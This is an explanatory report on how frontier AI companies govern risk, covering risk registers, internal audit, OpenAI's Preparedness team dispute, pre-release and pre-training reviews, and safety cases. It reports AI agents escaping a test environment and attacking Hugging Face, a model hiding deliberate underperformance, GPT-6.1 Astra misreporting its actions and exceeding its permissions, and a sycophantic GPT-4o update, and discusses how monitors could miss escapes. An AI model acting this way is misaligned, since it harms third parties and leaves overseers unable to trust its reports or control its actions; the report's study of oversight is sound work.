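A model that helps with safety research may also be one of the systems the research is meant to control. OpenAI found that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance when instructed to. It did not find that Astra would sabotage research unprompted, but a laboratory that relies on such a model needs checks that do not depend on the model's honesty. Automated attacks on a filter are easy to check because people can rerun the successful ones, but checking a long argument that a new model is aligned might take nearly as much expert time as the original research.

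Anthropic seems to doubt that automation alone will let its plans keep pace. It says automated AI research could advance faster than safety measures or governance, so it aims to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for how governments could influence the speed of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

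## Which team owns the risk

Anthropic's published roadmap lets outsiders see when the company has missed a safety deadline. Somebody inside the company has to notice that a deadline is at risk much earlier, while managers can still move staff or postpone a release. A risk function does this work. It consists of the people who identify, assess and track risk but do not build the product.

### A week in a risk function

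A risk function's main tool is a list of risks, often called a risk register. A useful entry describes what could go wrong, names the person who must deal with it, and records the latest evidence and any safeguards still missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites the chipmaker NVIDIA, which describes a repository of possible hazards, each linked to the company assets it could affect. NVIDIA's risk staff also interview engineers to pick up early signs of trouble.

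Suppose a laboratory plans to release a coding agent in six weeks, and its risk register includes the possibility that the agent escapes its test environment. The risk staff learn that engineers have given the agent a new tool, so last month's test results are out of date. They commission another test. The product manager objects that the tool can reach only approved websites. The risk staff ask who checked this and find that nobody has tried to bypass the restriction.

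By Thursday a tester has found a way around the repair. The head of risk records it as an unfinished safeguard, with an engineer's name and a deadline, and tells the executive who will decide on the release. If the engineer misses the deadline, she raises it again with someone more senior. Most of this work is dull, and a busy company can skip it for weeks before anything goes wrong.

Companies differ in how they report risks to senior leaders. Amazon's staff must report any test result above a critical threshold to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promises its leaders a detailed report on capability tests at least every six months. Amazon's rule works faster in an emergency, but it would not reveal that a safeguard was falling behind schedule. A regular report could, if it covered safeguards as well as capabilities.

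### The Three Lines Model in a laboratory

When lawyers, security staff and researchers each handle part of a risk, they may duplicate some work and leave other parts to nobody. Many companies, especially banks, use the Three Lines Model to prevent this. The product teams are the first line and are responsible for the risks. The risk function is the second line, and internal audit is the third. Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that the risk function gives the product teams expert help and also challenges them, while internal audit stays out of the company's main operations and tells the board whether the other arrangements work.

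The table applies the model to three companies. None of them has published its organisation in this form, so the placement of each team is an interpretation based mainly on the companies' 2025 frameworks.

| Line | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: builds the model and answers for its risks | Research and product teams, and the leaders who approve releases | Research and product teams, and the chief executive | Product teams, and senior executives designated as risk owners |
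| Second: advises and challenges | Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group | Frontier Red Team and, in part, the Responsible Scaling Officer | Office of Responsible AI |
| Third: assures the board | Empty in the framework | No internal audit function specified, though the company arranges compliance reviews | Internal audit, with unclear coverage of AI risk |

The role of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is hard to classify. Under the policy in force in 2025, the officer approved relevant decisions to train or deploy models and made sure the policy had enough resources. The officer and the chief executive received the reports on capabilities and safeguards, then shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the 2026 policy, the officer and the chief executive still approve the company's Risk Reports. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether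 the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them.

A person who approves a release is badly placed to give an independent opinion of it. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer, so he helped to lead the research that he might have to restrain. But a co-founder can probably get computing power and the chief executive's attention more easily than a compliance officer could.

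The Frontier Red Team tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. In 2025 it belonged to the company's policy division, under co-founder Jack Clark, which gave it some distance from the researchers who trained the models. Testing is only part of managing risk, and under the 2025 policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided how to respond to the evidence.

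Microsoft set up its Office of Responsible AI in 2019. The office writes company-wide rules and reviews especially sensitive uses of AI. Natasha Crampton has led it as Chief Responsible AI Officer. As of 2024, a council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, oversaw this work.

Microsoft's framework gives designated senior executives authority over risks, and Stelling and colleagues rated it the clearest of twelve companies' frameworks on who owns those risks. They found its description of the Chief Responsible AI Officer's duties much vaguer. On paper, Microsoft comes closest to filling all three lines, but an outsider cannot tell from the framework whether the officer can refuse a release or only advise against it.

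### What twelve companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues of the risk management organisation SaferAI compared twelve companies' frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave a higher score to a firm promise than to a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

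| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |

No company had a central risk function to coordinate all its work on AI risk. NVIDIA came closest, scoring 50% on that criterion because it described risk teams with the authority to intervene but did not specify their roles. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and eight for having an executive risk officer.

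A company that copied the best rule any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Low scores for analysis are easier to excuse than low scores for governance, because researchers are still working out how to measure many AI risks, while a company can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without any scientific advance.

These scores are based on published documents, though, and practice may be better or worse. OpenAI scored zero for a central risk function although it had created a Preparedness team, presumably because its framework did not describe a team with such a wide role. xAI, by contrast, promised to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests. The assessment also covers Anthropic's policy from before its February 2026 rewrite.

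G42's position needs extra caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so others can check whether the scoring was generous.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team that evaluates whether a company's risk management works. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. People often use the term more loosely for any check that a company carries out on itself, but a researcher who tests a colleague's model is not an internal auditor in Schuett's sense.

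Schuett argues that it is hard to know how much risk a frontier laboratory is taking, because dangerous capabilities can go unnoticed. Directors therefore depend heavily on what managers tell them. Internal auditors could identify practices that do not work and give the board a more accurate account of the risk. Employees could also take concerns to the auditors.

He supports this with research from other industries, where studies associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. This is modest evidence for AI, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and preventing fraud is a more familiar problem than detecting a model that deceives its testers. Still, an auditor can notice that a team has skipped a required test without knowing how to detect that kind of deception.

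Schuett accepts that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. Capture is a particular worry at a company whose founders control the board, because auditors would report to directors who owe their seats to the managers under review.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turn the proposal into four practical choices.

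The first decision is whether to audit the model, the systems around it, the laboratory's governance, or all three. Auditing the model, for example by checking whether dangerous-capability tests reflect its real behaviour, gives the most direct evidence. But it needs scarce experts, can delay a release, and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways to attack models. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills needed to audit the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of model weights, and the findings stay valid for longer. Audits of governance, such as who can override a safety decision, are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid the longest. Combining all three costs the most but makes it harder for a weakness in one area to go unnoticed.

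A company can give the work to an in-house team, which exposes fewer secrets, or to an outside firm, which is more independent. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with a Chief Audit Executive inside the company and outside specialists who see only the sensitive material their task requires.

Choosing how often to audit is difficult because the companies move so fast. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases in a row. Continuous auditing would keep up but take more of the engineers' time. It makes more sense to audit different subjects on different schedules, with frequent checks on monitoring and perhaps a yearly review of who may approve what.

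The information most useful to auditors is often the most dangerous to share. Incident records, interviews and system logs show much more about what happens in practice than policies and organisation charts, which describe what should happen. But logs and computer code could help a thief. A company can limit this danger by letting auditors inspect the material in a controlled environment or giving them access for a short time.

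Most laboratories would probably gain more at first from auditing systems and governance than from auditing models. Outside organisations such as METR already test models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks a company's wider controls or its compliance with its own safety framework. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, an auditor who was not a machine learning expert could have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring by comparing a list of the runs in which models could use tools with a list of the monitored runs.

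Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the assessment, so a company can comply without creating an internal audit team.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

According to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026), OpenAI created its Preparedness team in October 2023 to study severe risks from its most advanced models and find ways to reduce them before release. These risks included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, and models that could copy themselves. Other teams handled the misuse of existing products and the control of future superintelligent systems.

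OpenAI's first head of Preparedness was Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor. In July 2024 the company moved him to another research job (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, The Information), and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him. The following month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that people who focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "increasingly marginalized". Kokotajlo had left unhappy with the company's direction, but the sequence of changes gives his complaint some support.

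OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024. That October, Miles Brundage, who had co-chaired the 2017 workshop on malicious uses of AI, resigned as senior adviser for AGI readiness. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its work into other departments, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. When he left, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI.

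Candela left the Preparedness job in the spring of 2025 and joined a team working on healthcare. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had therefore begun dividing the work among teams more than a year before the August 2026 dispute.

In February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro joined OpenAI from Anthropic to lead its Preparedness team. The same month, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, and reassigned its members (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The company had described that team's purpose as making its systems safe, trustworthy and consistently aligned with human values. The team's leader became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August.

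In July, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was also leaving. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was combining safety and research under a new vice-president. The plan became public on 11 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it was not a response to the attack.

### What OpenAI and the Financial Times dispute

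In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the risks of AI that improves itself, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Adnkronos' Italian summary of the report.

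"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The company gave the same reply to other outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

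Engadget apologised for its first report and wrote that, as it understood, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web kept its original story but put OpenAI's reply above it. In that article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) noted on 18 August that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two sides disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. Both accept that the work continues, with different people leading different subjects. Nobody has contested that Scandinaro stopped being head of Preparedness, although OpenAI's statement does not mention him.

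A smaller uncertainty is where the specialists work. Constantin treats it as undisputed that they sit inside other, existing teams. OpenAI's statement only partly supports this, because it names the subjects and the person the leaders report to, but not their teams. If Engadget is right that only the head changed, the specialists may have been doing the same jobs all along.

Infobae, Adnkronos and several others repeated the Financial Times report, so their stories do not independently confirm it. OpenAI knows its own organisation best, but it had an obvious interest in denying the report weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Organisation charts from before and after July would resolve most of the dispute, but OpenAI has not published them.

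Even on OpenAI's account, the team has lacked steady leadership. Mądry led it for about nine months and Candela for about eight. About ten months then passed before Scandinaro took over and led it for no more than six months. Work on a safeguard that takes 40 weeks to build could easily start under one head and finish under another, or finish while the team has no head.

### A central team or specialists inside other teams

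Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the reorganisation as a way to connect safety more closely with model building. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying that the company's progress required "more robust" safeguards. His case is reasonable, because a biologist who works with the researchers training a model can learn about a new ability within days and suggest a change before it becomes difficult to make. Staff in a separate risk department may hear about the ability only when they receive the finished model, and engineers may find it easy to ignore people they seldom meet.

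Placing specialists inside other teams has two weaknesses. Their manager may also have a launch date to meet, which makes it hard for the specialists to insist on a delay, and each specialist sees only part of the company. One of the former employees who wrote to Obsolete described safety work at OpenAI as so divided that they could never be sure which promises the company had made, whether it had kept them or who was responsible for them. A central list of risks is meant to record this information.

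The Hugging Face attack involved hacking skill, the agents' willingness to exceed their instructions, and weak monitoring of a test, so it did not fit neatly under one subject. OpenAI's three research leaders match the three Tracked Categories in its framework, but the statement names no leader for the Research Categories, which include a model's ability to undermine safeguards or underperform on purpose. Those subjects may well have owners, but somebody has to decide who acts when a danger does not clearly belong to any one of them.

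On OpenAI's account, that person is probably Jain, since all three leaders report to her. Her independence depends on whom she reports to. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that one executive would run both the research and safety teams. If Jain reports to that executive, a serious objection to a new model would go first to someone also responsible for producing it. David Robinson, another senior member of the safety staff, left later in 2026 and publicly criticised the company's culture.

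A laboratory can keep most of the benefits of both arrangements by seating specialists with the engineers but having a central risk chief manage them. The risk chief would decide a cybersecurity specialist's pay, her promotion and which tests she must run, so the engineers' manager could not end an argument about safety by threatening her career. The risk chief would also keep the company-wide list of risks and could take concerns directly to the board. Specialists would still face social pressure from their colleagues, and the two managers would sometimes give them conflicting instructions.

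## Safety review before publication, release, internal use and training

A review point is a stage at which work must stop until someone makes a safety decision. A risk team's objections have no force if work can continue before anyone answers them. AI laboratories first set review points before publishing research, and later before releasing products. They now also review models before their own staff use them and before training continues, because a model that can act on a computer may do harm long before any customer sees it.

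### GPT-2 and the publication of research

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short opening with several paragraphs of plausible prose. Researchers often published a new model's weights along with the paper, but OpenAI released only the paper and the smallest of four versions. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

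OpenAI released the other versions one at a time over the next nine months. The table lists their sizes in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Announced its fears and withheld the rest |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing larger versions privately with researchers |
| 20 August | 774 million | Was studying misuse with four outside research groups |
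| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model | Had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" |

OpenAI considered outside research when deciding whether to release the full version of GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute raised concerns by training GPT-2 to write propaganda for several extremist ideologies. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to rely on alone.

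Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention and argued that secrecy mostly hurt academics who could not afford to train such a model themselves. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model. It had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing, which a government that wanted to produce propaganda could easily have paid.

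The fears about GPT-2 look exaggerated in hindsight, but the lack of visible misuse is only partial evidence of this, because OpenAI could not have recognised most machine-written text online. The delay was defensible as a low-stakes way to practise for more dangerous models. But OpenAI had not stated in advance what finding would have made it keep the full model private, so it could have cited almost any result to justify the release.

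*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022) describes a DeepMind committee of researchers, ethicists and security specialists that met every two weeks to assess projects and papers. Before releasing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts on questions including biosecurity. It then made the predictions freely available.

A publication review can also protect a company's commercial interests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The researchers said it was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. They also said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to Google DeepMind replied that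 it routinely published such work after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

Both accounts could be true of different papers. Outsiders cannot tell a safety decision from a commercial one unless the company records its reasons. An embargo that protects a trade secret may also delay a warning that other laboratories need.

### OpenAI's procedure for a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework replaces the improvised judgment of 2019 with a fixed procedure. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to any existing product that the company changes enough to make the old safety reports unreliable, for example by publishing the weights or letting customers retrain the model. It also covers smaller models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

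The group works from the capability report and, if the model needs safeguards, the safeguards report, which must also state the remaining risk and where the evidence is weak. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse earlier ones. When it reuses them, the group has to check that a protection designed for a chatbot still works for an agent with more tools.

When the group recommends further action, it tries to choose the least disruptive measure that deals with the risk. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The board can reverse that decision or order a different course.

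The Safety Advisory Group has little power of its own. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The leaders can also act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive therefore chooses the advisers and decides whether to follow their advice.

A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a committee that could delay a launch indefinitely might do so to avoid blame. But if the group wants more testing and the chief executive wants to launch, only the board can stop him, and it has to learn of the disagreement before the launch. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary. Those records would make it harder to hide an overruled warning, but they might come too late to prevent the launch.

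The framework has a fast track for urgent cases, in which the group reviews a report quickly and its chair works with the company's leaders on an immediate response. It is meant for dangers that emerge suddenly, for example through a new discovery about a model's behaviour, and managers cannot use it just to release a product sooner.

Ordinary reviews may have become faster. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to assess models, when they had previously had months. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* quotes Johannes Heidecke's reply that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation shortens the tests that software can run, but it helps much less when an expert needs several weeks to discover how to misuse an unfamiliar model.

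In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI added a requirement that staff document why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could make that judgment wrong. If staff later see one of those conditions, they have a written reason to reopen the decision.

### Google DeepMind's councils and Anthropic's two officials

Google DeepMind starts a review when a model sets off one of its early alerts, which may happen well before a launch. *All the labs AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes the company's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must approve the response plan. The rule's three examples of such bodies are the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

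Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, has led the AGI Safety Council, which concentrates on extreme risks. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president for responsibility, have jointly chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. All three are senior enough to change a plan, and the councils' power to approve plans is stronger than a power to advise on them. But the rule joins the names of the three councils with "and/or", so Google can choose which council reviews a plan. It also leaves open what happens if one council approves and another objects.

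Anthropic's 2025 policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but required staff to seek feedback from outside experts. The officer therefore helped make the decision, whereas OpenAI's advisers can only recommend, but this is an advantage only if the officer is willing to refuse.

### Models at work inside the company

A company normally uses its best model for weeks or months before anyone outside can, so a review just before release may come after serious risks have begun. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The model had advanced hacking abilities and was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

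A model can cause harm through internal use before it is released. If 1,000 employees each gave it 20 tasks every working day, it would complete 600,000 tasks in six weeks. Some would involve the company's own code and computers, so a model that inserted a hidden flaw could affect the systems meant to protect later models. An employee could also misuse the model, perhaps in a version without the usual refusals. A safety review in the seventh week might find the flaw, but the code would already be in use.

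Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover threats from the model and the company's insiders, and would argue that internal use is safe. A company could rely on that report until the model or its access changed significantly.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed five AI developers in November 2025 and found that their practices varied widely. One company said outside safety tests came after broad internal use had begun, another said they came before, and a third said only some came before. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, while another required as much effort as for a public release. Only one company reported logging all inputs and outputs of models used internally and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. None reported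 analysing all internal use for abnormal activity.

OpenAI answered that models at or approaching the Critical level need extra safeguards during development. Its framework already went somewhat further. It required strong safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, and it counted a new agent that substantially advanced the frontier as a covered release even if only employees would use it. But the Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 covered internal use only when a model might get round the people and systems overseeing it.

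After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI added a separate review before a model moves from research to internal use. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the new rules, staff first test whether the model slips past safety restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. They also replay records of earlier programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI then monitors everything the model does for employees, watching especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

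### Review before training continues

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. To catch this kind of danger, a company has to review the training and testing of its models.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores, so a badly designed task can teach it to cheat or to break through restrictions. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually become a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

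According to the blogger thezvi's summary of OpenAI's guidelines, staff preparing for a run would check the tasks and scoring, measure the model's alignment, and show that they could contain and monitor it. They would also write dissents, in which they imagine the run has gone wrong and explain how. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the run, and engineers would need a way to pause it and return to an earlier version of the model.

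Two of OpenAI's three approvers lead the research that the run is meant to advance. If all three must agree, the head of safety can block a run alone, but if a majority is enough, the other two can outvote her. Thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff as approvers, so that the power to refuse a run is not limited to one level of management.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, brought the review points together in three stages, with a safety review required to move a model from one stage to the next. The protections change from stage to stage because a model still in training may be poorly aligned but can stay isolated, while a released model has to behave well among millions of people.

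| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | An approved safety justification for any task in which the model acts as an agent |
| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow the model |
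| Release | Outside users and the tools they connect | Alignment, filters and later investigation | Wider safety tests, a review of warnings from internal use, and outside testing of the most capable models |

OpenAI has also given its staff a faster way to stop a model once they decide to. On 20 September its monitoring detected in less than 15 minutes that an agent in training had reached the internet, but about two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the work, according to 日本時事新聞. The company has since introduced a system, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, in which the computers running a model must get permission from a central service before producing each answer. This lets staff cut off a research task within 35 seconds. The model also stops if the service fails.

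This improves on a rule that depends on each researcher remembering to build in an off switch. The wording about who reviews the stages is less reassuring, because OpenAI wrote that its judgments "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not commit the company to consulting the group every time.

### A small safety case

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie each safety case to a specific context, so an argument that a model is safe to train offline does not justify connecting it to the company's email. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release.

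According to *All the labs AI safety plans*, Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

The example below is for a fictional month of training. A real safety case would have many more claims and could run to hundreds of pages.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
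| Claim | Training this model for another month is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company. |
| Argument | The model has no internet access. If it finds a way out, monitors will notice and staff will stop it before it can do serious damage. |
| Evidence | In 300 attempts, other capable models failed to escape from the same environment. Monitors caught 95 of 100 staged escapes, and staff stopped each of those within ten minutes. |
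| Defeating condition | The model reaches any outside system, learns to hide its plans from the monitors, or receives a tool that the tests did not cover. |

Even with no escapes in 300 attempts, the true success rate of escape attempts could be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A month of training might involve 100,000 tasks, and if the model tried to escape in 1,000 of them, a 1% success rate would mean about ten escapes.

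The argument also relies on the two protections failing independently. If the model escapes in 1% of attempts and monitors miss 5% of escapes, about one attempt in 2,000 should end in an unnoticed escape. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be skilled at avoiding notice. If monitors missed half of the escapes, the figure would be one in 200. The defeating condition therefore includes hidden plans, even though the model has not yet escaped.

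Evidence from past accidents has a similar weakness. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the activity from July through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay shows that the system can recognise that attack, but engineers who know how an attack happened will naturally look for its features. A safety case needs tests on attacks the engineers have not seen.

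thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research, an outside assessor, will examine: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, the models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim can fail separately. A model might have behaved well in internal use only because it had no good opportunity to attempt subversion.

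Thezvi doubts that meeting all of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries that a smarter system may find a danger that is not on a list of known ones. This seriously limits what a safety case can prove. The company is still better off with a written argument than without one, since staff can see which assumption failed and stop other work that depends on it.

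### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. In an interview with Maxwell Zeff of The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the newer model had become worse in two ways.

GPT-6.1 Astra raised concerns about honesty and about what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, which means staying within the task and the permissions the user has given. On honesty, the model performed worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. On scope authorisation, it went ahead without asking and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. For example, if a user asked such an agent to tidy some files, it might delete a shared folder without permission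 and then report that it had only renamed it.

Zeff reported that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing and that the company decided not to release the model. In the passages thezvi quotes, he does not say who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, Sam Altman or someone he had designated was responsible for it, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

Both problems are relevant to the safeguards OpenAI requires for a very capable model, because OpenAI may have to show that the model follows instructions and has little sign of deception. A model can therefore fail a release review even if it is no better at hacking than the one already on sale.

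OpenAI still hoped to put the same base model, the version from before the final rounds of training, through more reinforcement learning and use it for later GPT-6 models. That makes sense if the final rounds caused the problems. If the problems came from the base model, more training might only teach it to hide them, so the next review should compare the new models with both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra.

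The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they can do so when cancelling would be expensive, as with a model that customers loved and only the safety staff distrusted. Altman told CNBC that the cancellation was part of the normal course of business and that the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI already had a similar product on sale, so it had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel.

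### Learning from real use or shipping known flaws

OpenAI has long defended releasing models gradually and learning from how people use them, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The strongest argument for it is that real users do things that testers don't anticipate. OpenAI had worried that people would use GPT-3 for disinformation. In 2022 it reported that the misuse it had actually found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

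Rare faults are also hard to find in laboratory tests. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A million conversations would produce about ten examples. A limited release can supply that many conversations, so the difficulty of finding rare faults is a better reason for a limited release than for a full one.

Miles Brundage, who worked on GPT-2's staged release and later led OpenAI's preparation for AGI, now regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, he accepts that companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise. He objects when they release a model with known flaws and learn nothing faster by doing so. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been "a massive success". He argued that if AI is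 now too dangerous to develop much further, people know this because of iterative deployment.

Roon is right that companies have learned a lot from real use, but the Hugging Face attack does not support his case for releasing models. It happened during an internal evaluation, with a research model that customers had never used. OpenAI learned from the attack, which harmed another company, and a public release would have taught it nothing more about the gap in its containment.

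An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, better illustrates Brundage's complaint. Automated tests and a trial with users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI learned from public use how serious the problem was. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later was consistent with that promise.

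David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and the safety reports for 12 launches before resigning in autumn 2026, thinks the pace of launches makes such mistakes likely. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argues that the company moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He believes that fixing problems as they appear will no longer work once AI agents can act on their own, and wants laboratories to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

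Robinson's criticism carries weight because he wrote the documents that were supposed to show the reviews had worked. His comparison with nuclear power is much more useful for deciding when to release an agent than when to release an ordinary chatbot. A company can often correct a chatbot's mistakes within days, but withdrawing an agent from service does not undo a break-in or restore a hospital's files.

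A release review could require managers to list every known flaw and explain what they would learn from the release that they could not learn from a smaller trial, which would help separate useful learning from carelessness. Managers may have a good answer for a minor fault in a chatbot. But if an agent already ignores limits on its authority, releasing it to more users would mostly produce more examples of a problem the company has yet to fix.

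## Board committees and outside evaluators

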